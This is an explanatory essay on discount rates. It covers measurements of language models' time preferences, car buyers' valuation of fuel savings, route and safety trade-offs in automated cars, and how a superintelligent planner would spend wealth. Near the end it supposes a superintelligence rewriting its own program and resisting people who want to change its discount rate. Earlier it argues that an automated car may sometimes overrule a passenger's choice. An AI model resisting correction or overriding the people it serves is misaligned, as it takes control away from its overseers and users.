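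Qwen3-8B's reasoning resembles advice about recovering from addiction. Such advice presumably appears more often in its training text than accounts of how patients choose between $20 today and $55 next week.

### Choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic measurements, covering 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The researchers told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sums rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

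They then looked for the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. A perfectly consistent model would take the $100 whenever the later sum was below some threshold and the later sum whenever it was above, for a reliability score of 1. A model that always picked the option listed first would take the later sum half the time at every amount and score 0.5.

The overall rates ran from 3.8 to 11.4 per cent a year, and 14 of the 16 were below 8 per cent. Reliability ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher in newer models. The table shows seven of the models.

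| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
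| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |

Most of these rates are far below those of people in similar experiments. The typical person in Hardisty's studies would have refused even the largest one-year offer here, $120, so the test would have shown only that her rate was at least 20 per cent.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a higher rate for one month than for one year, which looks like the human tendency to discount short delays more steeply. Yet 12 of them had a higher rate for five years than for one, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. Even the steepest one-month rate involves little money. At 24.8 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview treated about $102.09 in a month as equal to $100 now. At its five-year rate of 9 per cent, the figure would have been $100.75.

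Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of waiting could explain the high one-month rates. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, and its written explanation mentioned emergencies, the risk of the payer defaulting, and the trouble of keeping track of a payment for an extra $5. These reasons are familiar from experiments on people, and none of them is a pure time preference.

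The researchers also gave the user one of 36 names to test whether small changes to the question affected the discount rates. The names made almost no difference. Across six models, the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in rates. But changing the name does not change the options or the task, so this result is weak evidence about how changing the procedure would affect the rates.

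### The same model asked in other ways

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one after a delay of a week to about six months. The answers yield a hyperbolic parameter k, which is like α but measured per day. The models' values ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041, about an eighth to a third of the human control group's 0.013. The highest value came from Qwen3-4B playing the heroin patient. Without the role, the models' values were at most a fifth of the control group's.

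The researchers then used the same 27 questions with the Qwen3 models, but varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, and searched for the point at which the model switched between the two rewards. The table converts the results into the amount in 30 days that would be as good as $100 now. The figures for the search are medians over only the questions where the model switched.

| Respondent | Procedure | k per day | As good as $100 now |
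|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | questionnaire | 0.013 | $139 |
| Qwen3-4B | questionnaire | 0.0025 | $108 |
| Qwen3-4B | search (26 of 27 switched) | 0.018 | $154 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | search (10 of 27) | 0.037 | $211 |
| Qwen3-8B | questionnaire | 0.0016 | $105 |
| Qwen3-8B | search (8 of 27) | 0.057 | $271 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | search (12 of 27) | 0.046 | $238 |

So Qwen3-4B appears five times as patient as people in one procedure and less patient than people in the other. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the questionnaire's scoring fits one value to all the answers, while the search produces a separate value for each question. Nobody ran the search on the human controls, so only the questionnaire allows a direct comparison.

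The individual answers are stranger than the medians. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week. When the later sum was smaller, it had mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. In another case, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. It gave almost the same reasoning both times, all of it for taking the money now.

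Even the low scores on the questionnaire are high compared with the results of *EconEvals*. Claude and Qwen3-8B both scored 0.0016, which makes $105 in 30 days equivalent to $100 now. *EconEvals* found that for the Claude models it tested, the equivalent amount in one month was between $100.48 and $101.02. The extra sum for waiting is therefore about five to ten times as large on the questionnaire, though the two studies may not have used the same versions of Claude.

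In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason before they answer. They offered Qwen3-4B choices with different delays and different percentage premiums for waiting, then estimated the premium at which it would be equally likely to choose either option. The premium fell as the delay grew, as if someone required $120 to wait a month instead of taking $100 now, but only $115 to wait a year. For Qwen3-8B, the premium rose with the delay, though the model discounted only weakly over short delays.

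Reasoning had made the models more consistent in other respects. They followed basic rules of rational choice more often, and Qwen3-4B nearly always took a gamble whose average payoff was higher than the sure sum, but this skill with probabilities evidently did not extend to delays.

### Deadlines and the order of options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some versions of the question required the investment to pay off by a set date. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the right answer did not depend on patience.

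The most closely studied model, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, chose the impossible option 47 to 53 per cent of the time because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Reversing the order reversed its answer in at least 94 per cent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse with longer deadlines, choosing money that would arrive too late 55 per cent of the time when the deadline was one year and 92 per cent when it was five.

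Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right answer 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that the Claude models did this with a crude rule, choosing the earlier payment for every deadline under ten years and the later payment otherwise. But that rule is correct for these two options, so a model that reasoned perfectly would have given the same answers. Moving the later payment to eight years would help distinguish the two explanations.

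The evidence for a crude rule is stronger for the smaller Claude models. Their choices began to depend on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, so that both payments would arrive in time, and also when the question gave no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later payment when it was listed second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 94 and 17 per cent.

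*EconEvals* also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and found an overall discount rate of 5.5 per cent, with a reliability of 0.82. At that rate, $100,000 in ten years is worth about three times as much as $20,000 in six months, so the model should have chosen the later money whatever the order. Its apparently reliable rate for $100 did not carry over to a larger investment.

The choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 depended much less on order, but they do not fit a rate of 5 per cent either. Waiting for the $100,000 earns about 18.5 per cent a year, yet GPT-5.4 waited only 62.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 only 81 per cent. Both always waited for $300,000. Their choices may reflect the risk of a ten-year investment, which a promise of $100 hardly involves.

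Like people, models give inconsistent answers when the measurement procedure changes, though the details differ. The order of questions affects people too, but few would keep choosing whichever of two investments came second. Models may also lack the human asymmetry between delaying a reward and hastening it, which Loewenstein attributed to the extra weight people give to losses. In gambles that Tak and colleagues offered it, Qwen3-4B showed almost no extra sensitivity to losses. It also set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of what people do.

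All of these studies used some form of choice, and none asked models to fill in a blank, so they can't show whether a model would answer Frederick and Read's two questions as inconsistently as people did. A model that is good at arithmetic might pick one interest rate and apply it to both questions, which would make it more consistent than most people.

### Changing the preference on request

An assistant that serves different people should be able to adopt different time preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model gave the number of the first question on which it would switch to the later payment, and the researchers converted this into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They compared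 the models' answers when told to be future-oriented with their answers when told to be present-oriented.

Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. They also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. GPT-4o tended to move in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model's answers were almost random.

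This test can't detect the kind of patience that *EconEvals* found. Over four weeks, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an annual discount rate of about 95 per cent, so a model with a rate of 5 per cent would get the same top score as one with a rate of 90. An identical answer in every trial may therefore mean that a model ignored the instructions, or that every rate it adopted was too low for the list to measure. The task also required the model to consider the whole list and answer with a single number, which is harder than choosing between two payments.

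Developers can also influence a model's answers by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B that distinguished short-term from long-term answers, and added that pattern to the model's activity while it ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

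*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a harder test of this method. The researchers derive the pattern from answers that do not involve money, then ask the model to advise a user on whether to take money now or more money later. Each condition has 768 questions, one for each combination of eight payment ratios, twelve delays and eight scales of amount. Because the scale changes while the ratio stays fixed, the design could also show whether a model discounts small sums more steeply than large ones, as people do.

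### Patience, arithmetic or a learned answer

A low measured discount rate may have little to do with patience. In *EconEvals*, GPT-5's rate stayed between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent at every delay, which resembles an ordinary return on savings. If a model compares each offer with the interest rate at which the user could save or borrow elsewhere, its measured discount rate reflects the interest rate it assumed rather than how much weight it gives to the user's future.

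The models can do the calculation. In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told them which interest rate the user wanted them to apply and offered sums just above and below the break-even point. All 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time on average. Arithmetic is therefore a plausible explanation for the low rates, but this result doesn't confirm it, because the models had to find a rate themselves in the main test.

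Weaker models seem to rely more on learned phrases. Qwen3-4B cited inflation when the delay was a single week, which sounds sensible but doesn't fit so short a period. Its patience on the questionnaire may also be a learned answer, since psychologists have used and discussed those 27 questions for decades. It was much less patient once the researchers changed the amounts, but the procedure also changed, which could explain the difference.

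A researcher could separate these explanations by telling the model that savings accounts now pay 12 per cent, without telling it which rate to use. If the return it required for waiting rose to match, it was probably comparing the offer with the bank. She could then say that the user can neither save nor borrow, or replace the money with days of relief from pain, which nobody can invest. If the model still gave later benefits nearly full weight, that would be stronger evidence that it is patient. If its answers changed with the wording but not with the facts about saving, a learned response would be more likely.

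Discount rates can change from one version of a model to the next. The rate for Google's models rose from 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while the rate for Anthropic's fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models discussed here, may not hold for their successors.

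## What a different discount rate would change in vehicles

Suppose an AI is helping a woman choose between two cars that differ only in price and fuel consumption. The more efficient car will save her $500 a year on fuel for twelve years, or $6,000 in all. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those savings justify paying about $4,980 more for it. At 15 per cent they justify about $2,710, and at 100 per cent only about $500.

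If the efficient car costs $3,000 more, it is worth buying at any discount rate below about 12.7 per cent. Every model in *EconEvals* had an overall rate below that, so each would recommend the car if it discounted fuel savings like the small payments in the test. The typical person in Hardisty's studies would turn the car down if she discounted fuel savings as steeply as prizes.

### What car buyers' behaviour implies

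Economists usually infer how buyers value fuel costs from how car prices respond when those costs change. When petrol gets more expensive, an inefficient car should lose value compared with an efficient one. The implicit discount rate is the rate that makes the change in a car's price equal the present value of the change in fuel costs over the rest of its life.

Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used sales records from about a fifth of American new-car dealerships between 1999 and 2008. When petrol rose by a dollar a gallon, the price of the most efficient quarter of used cars rose by $1,945 relative to the least efficient quarter. For new cars the relative price rose by only $354, but the market share of the most efficient quarter rose by 21 per cent and that of the least efficient quarter fell by 27 per cent.

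The implied discount rates ranged from −6.8 to 20.9 per cent after inflation, and most were in single digits. Most buyers who borrowed through the dealer paid interest of between −0.9 and 9 per cent after inflation for new cars, and between 2.8 and 16.9 per cent for used ones. Manufacturers sometimes subsidise loans, which explains the negative interest rate. Busse and colleagues concluded that buyers discount fuel costs at roughly the rates they pay on car loans.

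Their range is wide because they had to make assumptions about driving and demand. For used cars, one comparison gave a rate of 11.8 per cent with government figures for annual mileage and 4.4 per cent with mileages from the sales records. For new cars, manufacturers can respond to demand by selling more efficient cars instead of raising prices, so the change in price understates the change in what people would pay. The researchers corrected for this by assuming how strongly sales respond to price. The same comparison gives a rate of −4 per cent if a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 2 per cent, and 9.8 per cent if it cuts them by 5 per cent.

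Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, used an unusual event to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In November 2012, after a government audit, Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by one to six miles per gallon. The figures on the labels changed at once without any change to the cars themselves.

Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2 per cent, or just under $300. With future fuel costs discounted at 4 per cent, buyers valued each dollar of those costs at 39 cents of the purchase price for 2011 and 2012 models and 16 cents for 2013 models. At those valuations, buyers of the car that saves $500 a year would pay between $750 and $1,830 for savings worth about $4,690 at the 4 per cent rate. Paying $750 implies a discount rate of about 67 per cent, and paying $1,830 implies about 25 per cent.

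For all the affected models combined, Gillingham and colleagues calculated a discount rate of about 80 per cent, which they also described as wanting the money back in about three years. These descriptions don't match well. A buyer who wants her money back in three years would pay $1,500 extra for the car in the example, which implies a rate of about 32 per cent. At 80 per cent, she would pay only $620. Both rates are still far above the interest rate on a car loan. Gillingham and colleagues report that car makers likewise assume customers want to recover the cost of better fuel economy within one to four years.

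### Why the studies disagree

The two studies covered different buyers, years and kinds of information. Drivers see petrol prices whenever they fill up, but may look at a fuel-economy label only once. Most corrections to the Hyundai and Kia labels were also small, from one to three miles per gallon. Gillingham and colleagues mention survey evidence that some people treat similar cars as having the same fuel economy, so buyers may respond too little to small differences and about correctly to large ones.

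Some of the gap comes from how researchers calculate the figure. They can estimate directly how each car's price responds to its own fuel costs, or they can divide the average change in price by the average change in fuel costs. The results differ if the two changes are correlated across cars. At an assumed discount rate of 6 per cent, Gillingham and colleagues got 18 to 44 cents per dollar of fuel costs from their data with the direct method, and 40 cents to $1.01 by dividing averages. They class Busse and colleagues among those who divided averages. But the choice of method can't explain the whole gap, because two other groups used the direct method on used cars and got 76 cents and $1.01.

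The estimate from the labels also depends on what happened to sales. If Hyundai and Kia responded partly by selling fewer of the affected cars, the fall in price understates the change in what buyers would pay. The researchers found no clear fall in sales, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A 5 per cent fall in sales would roughly double the estimated value that buyers placed on fuel, but for most of the affected cars they would still have valued a dollar of fuel at well under a dollar.

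### Impatience, inattention and disbelief

Even if buyers undervalue fuel savings, they may not be impatient. Suppose three in five buyers never think about fuel, and the other two value fuel savings fully, using a 4 per cent discount rate. On average they will pay 40 cents for each dollar of savings, close to the higher figure from the labels, although nobody in the group has a high discount rate. Leard (2017), in *Consumer Inattention and Demand for Energy Cost Savings*, found that people differ in how much attention they give to fuel costs and in what they will pay to reduce them.

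*Looking beyond time preference* (McGowan, Denny and Lunn, 2023) tested two other explanations for people's reluctance to pay for efficiency. People may give too little weight to a benefit that arrives in many small parts, or they may underestimate what the parts add up to. Either error looks exactly like impatience when a buyer pays at once and saves gradually. The experiment suggested that both contribute to the reluctance.

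If buyers overlook fuel costs, better information should help. Consumer Reports' *Auto Buyers' Valuation of Fuel Economy* (2018) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical cars after seeing fuel economy presented in different ways. They were willing to pay the most for fuel economy when they saw the full government label, and those who saw any fuel information later ranked fuel economy as more important than those who saw none did. The evidence from real purchases is weaker. Gillingham and colleagues cite two experiments by Allcott and Knittel in which extra information about fuel costs had little effect on what people bought. Allcott and Knittel also found that people's beliefs about fuel economy were imprecise but correct on average, so ignorance alone can't explain why buyers might overlook fuel costs.

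Another possibility is that buyers already distrusted the labels on the affected Hyundai models before the November 2012 correction, and so had little reason to pay less after it. Gillingham and colleagues think few buyers did, because the news came as a surprise. They also considered whether buyers were slow to change their minds, but excluding up to a year of sales after the announcement changed the results only modestly.

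A newer explanation is uncertainty about fuel prices. *When Gas Prices Fluctuate, Efficient Vehicles Are Like a Hedge Fund* (Cutlip, 2026) reports that James Archsmith and Simon Levin found buyers will pay about 7 per cent more for fuel economy when petrol prices become more volatile. They attribute 16 per cent of what buyers will pay to a wish to avoid risk, and suggest that earlier studies made buyers look short-sighted by neglecting this. It isn't obvious why that would follow, because if part of the price is for protection against price swings, buyers are paying even less for the expected savings, which implies a higher discount rate. The suggestion could still be right if volatility tended to fall when petrol prices rose, because buyers would then seem to respond too little to the price.

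An AI adviser should treat these cases differently. It can correct inattention and bad arithmetic by doing the sums. If the buyer knows the sums and still prefers the cheaper car, she may be short of cash, plan to sell the car soon, or care more about this year than later ones.

### Minutes now against years of life

Buyers also pay more now for a car that lowers their risk of dying later. In 1995 the economists Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi used data on almost 3,000 American households to estimate how car prices varied with fuel efficiency and the risk of death. They took into account that buyers might discount both future fuel costs and future years of life, and found a rate of 11 to 17 per cent. That range included the interest rate on car loans in 1988, so it may largely reflect the cost of borrowing.

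An automated car makes a similar trade when it chooses a speed or a route. Researchers don't seem to have published measurements of the discount rate that automated cars apply to passengers' lives, so the following figures are illustrative.

A passenger with 40 years left to live can save ten minutes by taking a slightly more dangerous route. A planner with a discount rate of zero counts her death as the loss of 40 years. At 11 per cent, those 40 years count as about 9, because the later years have almost no weight. The table shows the largest risk of death that the planner would accept to save the ten minutes, assuming that a minute saved is worth as much to the passenger as a minute of life.

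| Discount rate | 40 years of life count as | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 2% | 27 years | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 11% | 9 years | 1 in 470,000 |
| 17% | 6 years | 1 in 310,000 |

The planner that doesn't discount accepts a little under a quarter as much risk as the one that discounts at 11 per cent. The assumption about minutes favours speed too much, because time spent in a car is worth more than time lost to death, but a lower value for the minutes would reduce every risk in the table by the same proportion. The choice of study also matters. Moore and Viscusi's rate of 2 per cent, estimated from dangerous jobs, gives a limit much closer to the one for the planner that doesn't discount.

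If the faster route adds a one-in-a-million risk of death to each trip and a passenger takes it 500 times a year, she saves about three and a half days a year. Her expected loss of life is 7.3 days without discounting and 1.6 days at a discount rate of 11 per cent. A car that doesn't discount would therefore avoid the route, while one that discounts at 11 per cent would take it, even if both used the same facts.

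Dreyfus and Viscusi's buyers behaved as though a life were worth $2.6 million to $3.7 million. At $3 million, for example, someone would pay $300 to reduce her risk of death by one in 10,000. Her choice already includes whatever discounting she does, so a designer who takes the value of safety from such choices and then has the car discount her later years would count the discount twice.

Removing her discount rate also has a large effect. If she would pay the $3 million for 40 years of life discounted at 11 per cent a year, each undiscounted year is worth about $335,000, and all 40 are worth $13.4 million. A car that used $13.4 million would act as though she valued her life more than four times as highly as she does.

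### The few seconds that driving software plans

None of this depends on how far ahead the driving software plans. To steer and brake, it plans the vehicle's movements over the next few seconds and keeps revising them. If it discounts within that period, the reason is usually computational, as with the γ used in training.

A yearly discount rate of 11 per cent reduces the value of a benefit ten seconds away by about three parts in 100 million, while a γ of 0.99 per tenth of a second reduces it by 63 per cent. To match passengers' patience, a designer would have to set γ almost exactly to 1.

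Too low a γ could still be dangerous. With a γ of 0.9 for each tenth of a second, a collision five seconds away has a weight of only 0.005, and a car on a motorway might not brake until it was too late to stop. The car would not be looking far enough ahead, regardless of how much the passenger values her old age. The penalty for a fatal crash accounts for those years, and designers have to choose its size separately from γ.

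### Serving a passenger or overruling her

A patient adviser can sometimes help an impatient buyer find a deal that is worthwhile at her own discount rate. If she borrows the extra $3,000 for the efficient car at 5 per cent over five years, she repays $693 a year and saves $500 a year in fuel. She is $193 a year worse off for five years, then $500 a year better off for seven. Paying the $3,000 in cash is worthwhile only if her discount rate is below 12.7 per cent, but borrowing it is worthwhile at any rate up to about 25 per cent. If she could spread the loan over all twelve years, she would repay $338 a year and be better off from the first year, however impatient she was.

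Car buyers care about more than fuel costs, as the debate over American fuel-economy standards shows. *Do Car Purchasers Undervalue Future Fuel Savings?* (Levinson and Sager) reports that the standards for model years 2017 to 2025 were expected to add $1,800 to the price of a new car and save more than $5,000 in fuel over its life. An article in Public Seminar (2023) describes the objection that buyers can weigh those savings themselves and may prefer to spend the money on safety, looks or performance.

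*How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?* presents evidence that buyers undervalue fuel savings but value performance highly. Manufacturers met tighter standards partly by forgoing improvements in performance, and the loss to buyers roughly cancelled the benefit of the fuel they saved. An AI that looked only at fuel could therefore save a buyer money on fuel but leave her with less of what she values in a car. It should compare whole cars, show her the yearly costs, and leave the choice to her.

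The case for overruling a passenger in a moving car is stronger. She can't perceive a risk of one in a million, and she may be annoyed about being late. If she chose a cautious setting at home and demands more speed in traffic, she may be giving in to a temptation she chose that setting to resist. In that case, holding her to her earlier choice would serve her interests, and she would probably agree that evening.

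The passenger may also have a good reason to hurry. Ten minutes matter far more on the way to a hospital than on the way to a supermarket, and a fixed rule would treat both trips alike. Even when nothing is urgent, people are entitled to take small risks with their own lives to save time, as they do when they choose to drive themselves. A car that always applied a zero discount rate would add several days of travel a year for a passenger who had considered the risk and accepted it. If she understands the risk and keeps asking for the faster route when she is calm, the case for refusing her is weak.

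She can consent only to her own risk. The faster route may also endanger pedestrians, other drivers and children in the back seat, who gain nothing from her early arrival, and her discount rate doesn't measure the value of their lives.

If a car counts years of life, its discount rate changes how it treats people of different ages. At a rate of zero, a child with 75 years left counts seven and a half times as much as an old man with ten, so setting the rate to zero for everyone doesn't make the car fair. At 11 per cent, the child's years count as 9.1 and the man's as 5.9, so the child counts about one and a half times as much. A designer can avoid weighing people by age by counting every death equally and limiting the risk that the car may impose on others, whatever the passenger wants. Within that limit, the passenger could choose how much of her own safety to trade for time.

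## How a superintelligence would allocate resources at different rates

A car buyer's discount rate affects a few thousand dollars over about a dozen years. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, might manage much of the world's wealth for centuries. Over such a long period, even a small change in δ, its rate of pure time preference, would have enormous effects.

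### A simple spending rule

Suppose a superintelligence manages 100 units of wealth that earn 5 per cent a year for ever. Each year it spends some of the stock on people's consumption and leaves the rest to grow. The population stays the same size and has no other income. Well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so doubling what people consume adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. (In the Ramsey equation, this is an η of 1.)

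The plan with the highest total of discounted well-being spends a fraction δ of the stock each year. This follows from the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg. On the best plan, r must equal the return on the stock, because otherwise the planner could do better by moving some spending to an earlier or later year. With η at 1, spending therefore grows at r − δ. A stream of spending that starts at c a year and grows at that rate has a present value of c/δ. The planner has 100 units, so c is 100δ.

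With a δ of 3 per cent, the planner spends 3 units in the first year, and both the stock and the spending grow by 2 per cent a year. With a δ of 0.1 per cent, it spends 0.1 units in the first year, and both grow by 4.9 per cent a year. These figures treat growth as continuous, so the growth rate is the rate of return minus δ. The table shows yearly spending.

| δ | At the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
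|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 13 | 1,803 |
| 3% | 3 | 8.2 | 22 | 164 |
| 17.5% | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.00007 | almost nothing |

The patient plan overtakes the 3 per cent plan in yearly spending after about 117 years, and in total spending after about 146. With present lifespans, almost nobody alive at the start would see either date.

The rate in the last row is the break-even rate on money from the American military's lump-sum offer of the 1990s. If a designer mistook it for δ, the stock would shrink by 12.5 per cent a year. After about twelve years people would receive less than under the 3 per cent plan, and after fifty years only 0.2 of the 100 units would be left. A rate of 5 per cent, close to the rate implied by several current language models' choices between sums of money, would keep the stock at 100 for ever.

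### Changing the assumptions

With logarithmic utility, the return does not affect the fraction spent, even if the return is uncertain. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes later people richer, so they gain less from each extra unit, and the two effects cancel.

The value of η matters much more. If η is 2, an extra unit does much less good for people who are already rich, and spending grows at only (r − δ)/2. The planner with a δ of 3 per cent then spends 4 units in the first year, and the one with a δ of 0.1 per cent spends 2.55. The more patient planner's annual spending overtakes the other's after 31 years. So a thirtyfold difference in δ can produce a thirtyfold difference in what people receive now, or less than a twofold difference, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

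A permanent return of 5 per cent is also hard to believe, because over a thousand years it would multiply an untouched stock by about five billion trillion. If the return falls as the stock grows, the planner saves until the return has dropped to δ, then spends the whole return each year. A planner with a δ of 17.5 per cent might not run the stock down to nothing either, because the return could rise as the stock shrank.

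### Why a planner with no time preference may never spend

At a δ of zero, the rule sets spending at zero, which is the worst possible plan. The planner reaches this plan through a series of apparent improvements. Suppose it starts by spending 3 per cent of the stock a year and considers spending 1.5 per cent instead. People would be worse off for the first 46 years and better off in every year after that. By year 92 the gains would have made up for the losses, and the advantage would then grow without limit. By the same reasoning, 0.75 per cent is better than 1.5, and so on. Whatever fraction the planner picks, a smaller one looks better, so there is no best plan.

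One fix is to set an end date. A planner that gives equal weight to each of the next thousand years, and none to later ones, spends 0.1 units in the first year, the same as the patient planner in the table. With a horizon of a hundred years, it spends 1 unit. But someone has to choose the date, and the plan leaves nothing for anyone who lives after it.

Ramsey, who set δ at zero on moral grounds, assumed a highest attainable level of well-being, which he called Bliss. His planner minimises the total amount by which people fall short of it. That total can be finite even over an infinite future, so a best plan can exist. An η above 1 has a similar effect, because it limits how much good extra wealth can ever do. With an η of 2 and a δ of zero, the planner spends 2.5 units in the first year. With an η of 0.5, even a planner that discounts always prefers to postpone spending if its δ is 2.5 per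 cent or less. Whether a planner can do without discounting therefore depends partly on η, which researchers have found hard to estimate.

Some economists have suggested ranking one plan above another if its running total of well-being eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule can compare plans whose totals are both infinite, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because under this rule halving the fraction spent is always an improvement. The planner could instead stop looking for the best plan and accept one that is good enough, but then the standard for "good enough" would determine how much people receive.

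### Extinction risk

So far, the planner has assumed that there will always be people to benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies planners who have no pure time preference but face a constant yearly risk M of human extinction. If the population stays the same size while humanity survives, well-being t years away gets a weight of (1 − M)^t, the probability that people will still exist to enjoy it. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, that weight is 0.90 after a century and 0.37 after a thousand years.

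Such a planner spends 0.1 units in the first year. The top row of the table therefore also describes a planner that cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, and discounts the future only because some future people may never exist.

A selfish person with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year would discount at about 2.6 per cent, because she adds her own risk of death to humanity's risk of extinction. A planner for the whole population can ignore individual deaths if births replace them, since somebody else will consume what the dead person would have consumed. The planner still discounts for the risk of extinction, which would leave nobody to consume anything.

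Discounting for extinction risk responds to evidence, unlike pure time preference. If the planner learned that the risk had fallen to one in ten thousand, it would spend a tenth as much now. If it knew the date of extinction, it would give full weight to every year before that date. But there are no past human extinctions from which to measure the risk, so, as Growiec and Prettner stress, the planner has to use its own belief about it. A superintelligence that put the risk at 1 per cent a year would spend ten times as much in the first year as one that put it at 0.1 per cent.

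A small extinction risk does not always rule out endless postponement. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the annual extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected number of people keeps rising, and so does the weight on each later year. The total is then infinite again unless there is another reason to discount.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge a high risk of extinction have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they expect less of a future to protect. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and an AI deciding whether to fund safety research would be considering such a measure.

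Part of the paradox remains even then, because a safer world gains more from the same proportional cut in risk. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and permanently halving the risk adds another 100. At 0.1 per cent a year, permanently halving the risk adds about 1,000 years.

But this depends on the risk staying constant. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next decade, perhaps because of a new technology, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year after that. Removing the first decade's risk adds about 100 years to humanity's expected future. If the risk instead stayed at 1 per cent a year for ever, removing it for one decade would add only ten years. A superintelligence that treated all extinction risk as a fixed discount rate would therefore undervalue safety work when it could do the most good.

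### A planner that keeps revising its plan

A superintelligence that learned from people's choices might discount hyperbolically. With the simple hyperbolic function, the weights on later years fall so slowly that they add up to infinity, and a planner with logarithmic utility would again postpone using its resources forever. The quasi-hyperbolic function, which Laibson illustrated with a β of 0.6 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99, avoids this.

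With logarithmic utility, the fraction spent now is 1 divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum is 60.4 here, so the planner spends 1.66 of its 100 units in the first year. It plans to spend only 1 per cent of the stock in each later year, but each year becomes the present when it arrives, so the planner spends 1.66 per cent again. After a century the stock is about half the size the planner originally planned.

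With logarithmic utility, a planner that foresees all its later revisions still spends 1.66 per cent now. But judged by its preferences in the first year, binding itself to spend only 1 per cent a year from then on would be worth about 14 of the 100 units.

People can sometimes commit to saving by using locked accounts, and a superintelligence might be able to commit itself by rewriting its own program to discount exponentially from the second year on. It would have no reason to remove the extra weight on the first year, because it prefers to spend more in that year. The new program would permanently favour the year in which the superintelligence made the change.

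The people the planner served might object if it bound itself tightly, because it would have to refuse them if they later had a good reason to spend more. It would be safer for designers to choose an exponential function from the start and let people change the rate. The planner would then have no conflict with its later self, but it might still resist people who wanted to change its δ, because the new plan would be worse by its current standards.

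### How the most patient owner ends up with the wealth

The discussion so far has assumed that a single planner controls everything. If several owners have different rates, the patient ones gain on the others because they spend less. Suppose two owners each have 100 units earning 5 per cent, one with a δ of 0.1 per cent and the other with 3 per cent. After a century the patient owner has 95 per cent of their combined wealth, and after two centuries 99.7 per cent. If an owner with a δ of 0.1 per cent started with 1 per cent of the wealth and everyone else had a δ of 3 per cent, the patient owner would have half of it after about 158 years. If everyone else had a δ of 17.5 per cent, it would take about 26 years.

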